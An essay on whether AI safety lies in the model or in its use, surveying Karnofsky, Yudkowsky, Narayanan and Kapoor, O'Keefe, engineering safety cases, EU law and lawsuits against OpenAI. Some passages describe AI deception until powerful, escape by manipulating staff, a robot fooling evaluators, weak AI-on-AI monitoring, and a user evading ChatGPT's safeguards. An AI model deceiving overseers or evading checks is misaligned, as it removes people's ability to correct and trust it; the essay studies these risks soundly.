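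Miller's test can be applied to the system that wrote letters for the bank customer and the swindler. If the system has a filter that blocks letters written in a bank's name, it embodies a value, because the filter has hardly any purpose except to prevent fraud. The ability to write a clear, courteous letter has many purposes unrelated to fraud, so it fails the test for embodying a value that concerns fraud. Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove the ability neutral. But the result suggests why the thesis is more plausible for a general-purpose model than for a dike.

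Even if Pitt is right about values, it doesn't follow that an AI's safety lies in its use. Nitroglycerine doesn't endorse anything either, but driving it over a bumpy road is dangerous however kind the driver is. Anyone who holds this view of safety therefore needs a further reason to think AI is more like a knife than like nitroglycerine.

### Intelligence for a job

Russell Wallace, a contributor to the Extropians' email list, offered such a reason in May 2007, after another member asked each camp for a short statement of its view. In *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea* (2007), he argued that the question of Friendliness comes from anthropomorphism. In his view, people have met only one kind of general intelligence, so they imagine an artificial one as a metal man with a will of his own, whose motives they would have to trust.

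Wallace compared intelligence to flight. An F-22 fighter flies much faster than any bird, but it needs people to refuel it, maintain it and build the next one, while birds do the equivalent for themselves. Engineers might one day be able to build an aircraft that did these things too, but they would have no practical reason to. So it makes little sense to ask when aircraft will reach "bird-level flight", and Wallace thought the same of "human-level" AI. In 2007, computers were already a quadrillion times better than people at arithmetic but very poor at almost everything else.

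Wallace argued that a program *p* can be scored for intelligence only on a particular job *j*, so the function has to be *intelligence(p, j)* rather than *intelligence(p)*. Jobs come from the real world, which people run, so in his view people have to stay involved. He also argued that an AI on its own would have no motive to build a better AI and no reason to prefer one design to another. He concluded that whether AI will be Friendly is about as relevant as whether it will be bearded or clean-shaven.

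Friendliness seems to fit the same notation. Let *F(p, j)* be the good that program *p* does in job *j*, with harm counted as negative. Suppose the letter-writing system does 1 unit of good with each honest letter and 500 units of harm with each swindler's letter. If one letter in 1,000 is for a swindler, the average is 0.999 − 0.5, or about half a unit of good per letter. If the users change so that one letter in 100 is for a swindler, the average for the same program is 0.99 − 5, or about 4 units of harm per letter.

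But a function of two variables may hardly vary with one of them. A program that secretly put its maker's account number into every letter about money would rob the bank customer and any other honest user, so people could call it unfriendly without mentioning a job. One can also score *p* alone by taking the worst job it might be given, as Yudkowsky's bridge designer does by planning for fifteen-ton trucks. How much the job matters is a question of fact about each program and can't be settled from the notation.

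Wallace's argument also requires that people supply every job *j*. He defends this mostly by denying that an AI would have motives of its own, but Yudkowsky was worried about machines that would have such motives. An AI told to earn money might give itself the job of acquiring more computers. The people who run the world also include swindlers. If they supply some of the jobs, that is a reason to care about who uses an AI, but it hardly makes the AI's safety trivial.

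### Tool AI

Wallace expected AI to have no will of its own because nobody would need it to have one, whereas Holden Karnofsky proposed deliberately leaving it out. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012) why he had a low opinion of the Institute as a place to donate.

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a powerful agent safe by getting its goals right beforehand. In a passage that LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he imagines that the Singularity Institute has an apparently airtight argument that its AI is Friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them.

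His alternative, which the site reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was a tool like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by factors like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Because the program isn't designed to get her to go anywhere, tricking her would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that both start by calculating what action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, and so leave out the acting. In his view, a tool with general intelligence would be neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, because it wouldn't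 want anything, and it might help people work out how to build a Friendly agent.

Karnofsky answered three objections that he expected. The first was that AI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would turn it into an agent. He suggested that people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. He replied that it could explain what data would help and leave the collecting to people. The third was that somebody might build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents.

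Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that an instruction to make suggestions and not do anything is "just more English", and that the dangers appear when somebody tries to turn it into a program. He argued that tools would not be much easier to get right, though he didn't deny that they might be somewhat safer. He thought that judging the difference called for the same specialists who worked on Friendly AI.

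One difficulty is finding the best plan. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best, but no real program could do this. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution exactly, researchers needed about 30 years to show that 20 moves are always enough and to write a program that finds such solutions. A planner that does better than people at open-ended problems would, like those researchers, have to do original research and write its own code, so its answer would depend on the methods it happened to invent as well as on the question.

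Explaining the plan is harder still. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might name a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and nobody could check it. People could require the planner to give explanations they understand, but then it would have to choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, so the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the program on outcomes instead of accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because it might then tell people useful lies.

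Karnofsky made a more exact proposal in the comments. It used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best plan, then use one fixed method to print it and another to answer questions about it. Neither method would be designed to affect the reader. People would check the plan for harmful consequences, adjust the program, and carry out the plan themselves once it looked safe.

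This avoids the problem in the patient example, since no part of the program picks an answer based on what it will make the patient do. But Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody would know what these programs represent. One might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of something no human has thought of. Also, AIXI can only aim at a pattern in its input, such as a picture of a healthy patient, not at the patient's health. Nobody knew how to fix this, even for a toy universe.

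Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's arguments together seem to reveal a real dilemma. If a program reports by a fixed rule, it has no reason to mislead anyone, but people may not understand the report. If it instead searches for the report people will understand best, it is again choosing how to influence them. Tools are therefore safest when the user can check the answer, as a driver can check a route. A user who carries out a plan she can't understand is acting on the program's behalf, and her being human adds very little protection.

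People may not bother to stay involved anyway. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that he writes a program to answer some question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky gave examples of software that already acted without human approval, such as a car's stability control and high-frequency trading programs. A tool's safety therefore depends on everyone who has one deciding not to let it act on its own answers. Karnofsky had noticed that IBM's quiz program Watson could either display its candidate answers with their scores or speak one of them on television. This suggests that being a tool is often a property of the product people build around a program, not of the program itself.

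Karnofsky later changed his mind about how much the distinction mattered. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had thought it a likely reason why experts ignored the Institute. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he reported that he hadn't found any AI researchers who used the argument. Reinforcement learning also seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool, and the new methods made it extremely hard to see why a program gave the answer it did. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

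AI systems are no longer "extremely non-agentic", as a commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* described them in 2023. The commenter thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because the systems had become very general but not agentic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a tool, and their index of essays, *At a glance*, lists several from 2026 about AI agents that write software or work through long, messy tasks.

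### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would apply to both tools and agents. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they argued that a model can't prevent its own misuse, however well its developer trains it to refuse, because it has no information about what people will do with its output. They compared trying to make a model that can't be misused to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

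Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails that used public information about the target. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the target's current project and ask her to open a document. A real colleague could have written the same email, and the harm is in the document, which the model is never shown.

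The argument can be put in steps:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that aren't in the request.
2. The person making the request decides what the model sees, and a criminal will leave those facts out.
3. So the model may get the same request from an honest person and from a criminal.
4. It has no way to treat the two differently.
5. So it can refuse the criminal only by refusing the honest person as well.

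Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to write an urgent email to a colleague, and 10 of them plan to use it for phishing. If all the requests look alike, a model that refuses half of the phishing requests will also refuse about 4,995 honest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to other dangers. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a model could be sure not to help only if it refused to help with any bioengineering. A model can help a propagandist without producing false statements, for example by summarizing a true news story to which the propagandist later adds misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Similarly, a model can't determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

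The argument is sound for requests that look alike, including the swindler's. It doesn't apply when users reveal a criminal purpose, and Narayanan and Kapoor also allow a few exceptions for content that is bad whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images of adults who haven't consented, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented, so this was another example of their rule. In a correction, they agreed, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images and that they consider this tradeoff worthwhile.

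A model that can't tell a kind of misuse from similar harmless requests can still prevent it if the developer has the model refuse them all. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, but refusing to generate any nudes would sacrifice fairly little. Someone therefore has to work out what a blanket refusal would sacrifice for each danger, and for a few very dangerous requests the sacrifice may be worthwhile.

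### Four recommendations

The most important of Narayanan and Kapoor's four practical conclusions is that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of known harmful sites already block phishing, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They also want people to assess "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In earlier work with a larger group, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Those judgements were about the models of early 2024, and a new model can change them. One of their readers objected that a small marginal risk is a poor excuse, since a company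 might reasonably want its product to be safer than the general internet.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can review each customer's past requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to catch this way than by having a model judge each request as it arrives. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal, and a criminal is only 1.05 times as likely as an honest customer to make each of the account's requests. One request is almost no evidence. But if the requests are independent, 200 of them multiply the odds by 1.05<sup>200</sup>, or about 17,000, which makes it roughly 95% likely that the account is criminal. Real requests aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, and a criminal could spread the work over many accounts. Still, a company that sees the whole account has far more evidence than a model that sees one request.

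Narayanan and Kapoor's other two recommendations concern "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They think it is a waste to red-team a model to find out whether people can misuse it, because people always can. They want testers to find out instead what attackers can newly do with the best models, for instance whether AI can run a whole hacking operation from choosing the victim to covering its tracks, so that others have time to prepare. They also want outsiders to lead this work. Developers may prefer not to look for some kinds of misuse, because they can train a model not to give a dangerous answer, and so avoid bad publicity, but have no such fix when criminals misuse ordinary emails.

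Unlike many people who consider technology value-neutral, Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses of their models, bear some moral responsibility for the harm from bad ones. They think it would suit developers if safety were a property of the model, because a company could certify its model as safe and then owe nothing for what users did with it.

Readers of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, found the title too strong. One who teaches law pointed out that hijackers can misuse aircraft, yet societies go to great lengths to make aircraft safe in ordinary use. Another complained that the essay doesn't distinguish the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety from the claim that they can't be a safety problem. The arguments about phishing support only the first claim. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* took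 a position in between.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

In a 2001 footnote about cigarette advertising, Yudkowsky also held that nobody can make a tool proof against misuse. He concluded that people should build something that isn't a tool, with a purpose of its own and enough understanding to recognise a bad use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the same premise that people should guard the places where the harm would happen.

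*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, considers something close to Yudkowsky's solution. A model could judge a user's intentions better if it knew a great deal about the user, for example through extensive access to personal information. But the essay argues that this would make people less safe. Such access breaks the security principle of "least privilege", under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and it gives attackers a new way to steal private data.

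This is a good reply for current products. To catch the swindler, the model would need information about the private affairs of everyone who asks for a letter, and the swindler would be the person most likely to give it false information. The reply is less convincing against Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which might infer someone's intentions from very little evidence. But even a superintelligence couldn't tell a bank clerk from a swindler if both made the same request and it had no other information.

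The 2025 essay also develops the phishing example, in which an attacker's software might have a model scan social media for personal details, pick out targets, write the messages and then use the stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is malicious by itself and that the plan connecting them exists only in the attacker's code. This is more convincing for the earlier tasks than for the last one, since a request to log in with other people's passwords is a fairly strong sign of malicious intent. They don't oppose training models to refuse, which they say reduces harmful and biased output and hinders casual offenders. But they expect determined attackers to get around it, and they worry that a model too restricted to find software flaws would be useless to the people who defend computer systems.

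Some proponents of this view hold that regulators are right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. They cite self-driving cars as a favourable case, because Waymo was cautious and came to lead the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They admit that social media went worse, partly because harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they announced that they had renamed their newsletter after their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and were turning that essay into a book for 2027. Their index still lists the 2024 essay among the foundations of their approach. Some of their newer work does examine the AI itself. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper in which they and their coauthors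 propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. This doesn't contradict the 2024 essay, which was mainly about misuse and made weaker claims about accidents. But rules about users can't fix an agent that does a task correctly one day and ruins it the next for the same honest user.

### Goals that no user supplied

A more serious problem for the view is an AI that does harm without anyone asking it to. One of the newsletter's readers wrote in 2024 that users would want to know that a model won't decide by itself to do something malicious, and that whether it will "seems a model property". The IEET essay makes a similar point against value-neutrality, that an autonomous weapon can kill people by itself.

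All four arguments depend on the bad purpose coming from a person. Pitt attributes the values to people, Wallace says people give the AI its jobs, and Karnofsky's tool has no goals of its own. In Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the model fails to prevent harm because the criminal knows the purpose of the request but the model has no information about it. If the AI has a harmful goal of its own, the user and the email scanner lack information about the purpose instead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

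Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the 2025 essay. They don't rule out such behaviour, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Their first argument is that companies give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might steal them or break traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

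Early tests can catch a machine that is merely obtuse, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, because passing those tests is part of its strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's insides and use other AIs to help detect deception. They may be right, but an engineer who searches a model for signs of deception is treating deception as a property of the model. This part of their answer is therefore inconsistent with the claim that safety lies in use alone.

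The better argument for this view is that defences outside the model work against an AI with bad goals as well as against a criminal. If a bank requires two employees to confirm any large transfer by telephone, the rule stops both a swindler who uses an AI and an AI that tries to take the money for its own goals. The bank doesn't have to find out which of them is responsible or what the AI's goals are. People can therefore get real protection without solving the problem of giving a machine good values, which is a considerable attraction because that problem is still unsolved after 25 years.

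How far this view holds depends on how capable the AI is. The bank's rule works as long as the AI can't imitate both employees' voices or persuade them to say yes. Yudkowsky assumed an AI that could get past every such safeguard, so only the AI's own goals would protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to strengthen the safeguards as AI improves, partly by using AI.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. The comparison is fair, but just as astronomers had to measure the asteroid, researchers would have to study the AI itself to settle whether it would pursue harmful goals that nobody gave it.

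## The view that safety is divided between the model and its setting

A well-behaved model isn't enough to keep people safe, as phishing shows, but it may still make a difference. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, took this middle position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, his May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He thought they had made some important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to change the model and sometimes the system around it or its setting. He thought that choosing well takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either option are unhelpful.

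O'Keefe's claim is about where to act, which isn't always where the harm comes from. A swindler is to blame for his thefts, but the easiest remedy may still be a filter in the AI system that writes his letters. So someone could accept O'Keefe's whole position and still think that only people are good or bad. But the position does suggest a practical test of where to intervene against each danger, which is where doing so would prevent the most harm for the least sacrifice.

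### Choosing where to act

Suppose a model can't tell a group of requests apart. Let *p* be the share that come from people who will do harm, *H* the harm each of these people does with the answer, and *B* the benefit to each honest user. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one user in 1,000 is a swindler and the letter-writing system still does about twice as much good as harm, the model should write the letters. Suppose instead that people ask how to make a virus more contagious. An answer does 1 unit of good for each honest user, but one user in a million is a would-be mass murderer, who would do 10 million units of harm. The average harm per answer is 10 units and the average benefit is about 1, so the model should refuse, although nearly everyone who asks is honest. *H* has to count only the harm that the answer adds, since refusing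 prevents little harm if the murderer can find the same answer in a library.

The remedy in the second case is to change the model, but whether that is right depends on *p*, a fact about the users. A laboratory that vets its staff can bring *p* close to zero, and then the refusal only gets in the way of research. A developer might therefore do best to train the model to refuse by default, then lift the restriction for deployers that know who their users are.

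That arrangement doesn't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't install a filter on somebody else's computer, and a little further training is often enough to remove a model's habit of refusing. Adding knowledge that the model never had is harder, so a developer may prefer to leave texts about dangerous biology out of the training data. The setting matters just as much for such a model, but the developer no longer controls it, and has to build any protection it wants to provide into the model.

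Vetting users doesn't help against a model that steals from honest customers by inserting its maker's account number into their letters. Each bank could check outgoing payments, but repairing the model once makes more sense.

### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In the traditional "downstream" approach, engineers assess a product in the place where people will use it. "Upstream" safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

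In their example, the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home and in a factory. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use and take great care over its control software. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before they come near it.

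A downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work back to the faults that could cause it, like a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. They also ask whether the machine would be safe if it worked exactly as intended, which engineers used to neglect. The result is often a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific job in a specific environment, so a safety case for a robot in general would hardly make sense.

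Upstream work is quite different. Google DeepMind, for instance, set thresholds for dangerous abilities in four areas: acquiring the resources to run more copies of itself, helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. McDermid and colleagues point out that an AI with the first ability might use it to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. They write that, from a downstream point of view, nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application. That goes a little too far, because an AI that takes over computers without permission already causes a problem for their owners, whatever it uses them for.

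ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows engineers to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", without knowing where it will go. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor of this kind and found it difficult, because a carmaker might fit motors to all the wheels, to the rear wheels only or to the rear axle, and the engineers had to consider every arrangement. Analysing one actual car would have been simpler. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so a complete analysis out of context seems hopeless. A partial one can still be worthwhile, because some faults matter almost anywhere, such as a motor catching fire or a model deceiving its user.

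McDermid and colleagues want each side to learn from the other. Downstream engineers need to know what general models can do and how they tend to go wrong. One known weakness is "distributional shift", in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. This is too vague to act on until engineers turn it into specific questions. For a self-driving car, they have to ask things like whether German road signs differ from French ones in meaning, or in size, which affects how far away the car can detect them. The researchers admit that there is no general method yet for translating such weaknesses into hazards.

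Upstream developers, in turn, could learn not to rely on one line of defence, and to check that their defences don't share a weakness. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests, and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, only 1% of harmful requests succeed. But if the filter is a copy of the same model and the same tricks work on both, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the filter adds nothing. Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues raise this problem against proposals to use a trusted AI to verify the safety of another, since two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations.

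They also compare models' failure rates with the targets set for dangerous machinery. In some tests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time, whereas engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours. The comparison doesn't settle whether the models are acceptable, which depends on their use. A one-in-five failure rate may be tolerable if a failure produces a rude limerick, but not if the model is planning a ship's route.

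This approach assumes that there will be time to examine an AI before it can hurt anyone. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that there may not be for advanced AI. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, but a sufficiently capable AI could escape the developer's computers during testing by manipulating staff or exploiting hardware flaws. The tests may also give misleading results. In one of Korzekwa's examples, a robot learned to hold its hand between an object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the object.

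Korzekwa's argument is a good reason to check for safety before release. It is a weaker reason to reject dividing safety between a model and its setting, because a developer's laboratory is also a setting, with its own users, rules and locks. A downstream engineer could write a safety case for the laboratory, but it would have to show that the locks will hold against an AI whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

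### What a design can embody

The engineers' division has a counterpart in philosophy. People who think technology is value-neutral put all the values in the user. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, put some of them in the object, but only under certain conditions. On their account, an object embodies a value if:

1. its makers designed it for that value;
2. using it properly tends to promote that value;
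3. it does so because they designed it that way.

A sea dike meets all three conditions for the value of safety. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it to, so it doesn't embody killing. The makers of a faulty pacemaker designed it for the patient's well-being, but it doesn't embody that value because it doesn't help the patient.

An AI model can resemble any of these. If a developer successfully trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, the model embodies safety in the same sense as the dike. Its ability to write a courteous letter is like the bread knife, because a swindler can use it for a purpose that was never part of the design. If a developer trains a model to be honest but it flatters its users, the model is like the pacemaker.

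Van de Poel separates the values that designers intend, the values a design embodies, and the values that people realise by using it. If the design is sound and people are misusing it, the way they use it should change. If the design doesn't do what its makers intended, new rules for users won't be enough. The same distinction is a reason not to judge a design by a single result. One fatal accident doesn't prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional or someone may have misused the car.

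The third condition makes embodiment stricter than safety. The careless programmers who by luck produced an AI that reliably does good would have a safe AI, but it wouldn't embody any value they had in mind, because its goodness wouldn't be due to their design. A passenger wants to know whether the brakes work, and has no reason to care whether they work for the reason the engineer intended. The condition therefore seems more useful for judging what the designers achieved than for deciding whether to trust the AI.

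A similar difficulty arises with bad effects. Suppose a system that recommends videos steadily pushes people towards others who share their opinions, although its designers only wanted to please customers. On this account the system doesn't embody a bad value, because nobody intended one. Van de Poel answers that once designers know about a regular harm, they have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody the good value it should have had. Klenk (2020) offers a rival account in which an object's value depends both on its own properties and on things outside it that give us reason to value it. If we ignored designers' intentions altogether, we could say that the recommender embodies a bad value, but we might also have to say that a bread knife embodies killing.

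This matters for AI models because developers train a model and then find out what it does, whereas an engineer decides how high to build a dike. A model may therefore have many dispositions that nobody chose, and an account that mentions only intended values explains little about them. Van de Poel notes that an AI that keeps learning after release can also, unlike a dike, lose a value that its designers successfully gave it.

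The hardest question about the condition of proper use is who decides what is proper. A bread knife has a clear purpose, but a chatbot can be used for almost anything, so in practice its developer sets the limits in its terms of use. A company could then make any design look good by declaring every harmful use improper. To prevent this, the account needs to limit what makers can rule out, and the obvious limit is that they should answer for misuse they could easily have foreseen.

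### Trying to do what someone wants

In his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, divided safety differently. He defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property now called intent alignment.

Christiano's definition of alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do, not what it knows or how well it succeeds. An aligned AI might buy apples for someone who prefers oranges because it has misjudged her tastes, or make a serious mistake because it lacks knowledge about the world. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who wants to help but can still get things wrong. He wanted to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is.

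Whether the results are good then depends largely on the operator. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001 was supposed to learn to refuse Saddam Hussein's requests, but an AI that was intent-aligned with him would try to do what he wanted. If it were also very capable, its alignment would make things worse for everybody else.

Christiano's definition requires specifying whom an AI is aligned with. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for letters in a bank's name, and it refuses a swindler who asks for one. The model is doing what the developer wants, so it is aligned with the developer but not with the swindler. The developer, deployer and user of a commercial system may all want different things. Somebody has to decide whose wishes come first, and that decision can differ between two products built on the same model.

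Even so, intent alignment would be valuable. The most serious problem for people who locate safety in use is an AI with harmful goals that no user gave it, and an intent-aligned AI has no such goals. The remaining dangers would come from people, and societies have some practice in handling those with laws, passwords and police. The developer would be responsible for making the AI try to help, and everyone else for making sure that the wrong people don't get its help. This division of labour is attractive, but keeping the AI's help from the wrong people gets harder as the AI improves. Police who can cope with a swindler who writes his own letters may not be able to cope with one whose AI can do the work of a thousand experts.

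### Duties in European law

Lawmakers have to settle the question because a court must decide who pays when somebody is hurt. Two European Union laws divide the responsibility in different ways.

The AI Act of 2024 attaches some duties to models and others to uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce any risks to society and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained on AI as Normal Technology that policymakers were looking for such a threshold without any meaningful basis for choosing one. The threshold leaves out how people will use the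 model, but a regulator can check whether the model exceeds it before anyone uses the model.

Other duties depend on the use. The Act lists "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets credit. The supplier of a system for one of these purposes must manage its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch for problems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring.

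A company can also change roles. If it turns a general chatbot into a system for sorting job applications, it takes on the duties of a supplier of high-risk AI, even if it hasn't modified the model. This is close to what McDermid and colleagues would recommend, with upstream duties for the developer, downstream duties for whoever chose the use, and a requirement that information pass between them.

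The second law, a new directive on product liability, is about compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given factors such as its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning.

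The directive's preamble makes it hard for a maker to choose its own definition of misuse. Foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by children. A maker also can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

If a faulty model makes another company's product defective, the directive can make both companies liable for all of the damage. "Divided" is a slightly misleading word, since one company's responsibility needn't reduce the other's. The same is true of safety in general. If either a better model or a better filter would have prevented a death, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the fault lay in each.

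### The suits against OpenAI

American courts are now considering the question in lawsuits over deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation concerns the system, and it would stand even if nobody could have trained a better model.

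OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the user's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company also said in its filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. To the extent that anything caused the death, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. TechSpot adds that the company relied on its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm.

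That list combines very different claims. A use can break the rules and still be easy to foresee, as speeding is. The rule against asking about suicide is evidence that OpenAI expected people to ask. Claiming that the use was unforeseeable would be a much better defence, but that claim is harder to believe when the product responded to him by recommending help.

The 100 referrals also support both sides. They suggest that the model often behaved well, which is relevant to whether its design was defective, but also that the system had a good deal of information about the danger. A long series of conversations about suicide gives a model signs of what the user may do, whereas a phishing email doesn't show how the sender will use it. OpenAI says Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.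 The family accuses the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, said Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order lists Raine's among them. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so a decision on the misuse defence may not come soon.

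Another suit concerns Sam Nelson, who was 19 when he died after combining drugs and alcohol. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began recommending doses and combinations after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If that is right, the product changed while the user and his purpose stayed the same, so the change in the advice must be due to the product. In the swindler's case, it was the user who changed. OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that it has continued to strengthen its safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents also cite a California law under which a company can't defend itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves companies and users to argue about their own shares of the blame, with no share assigned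 to the AI.

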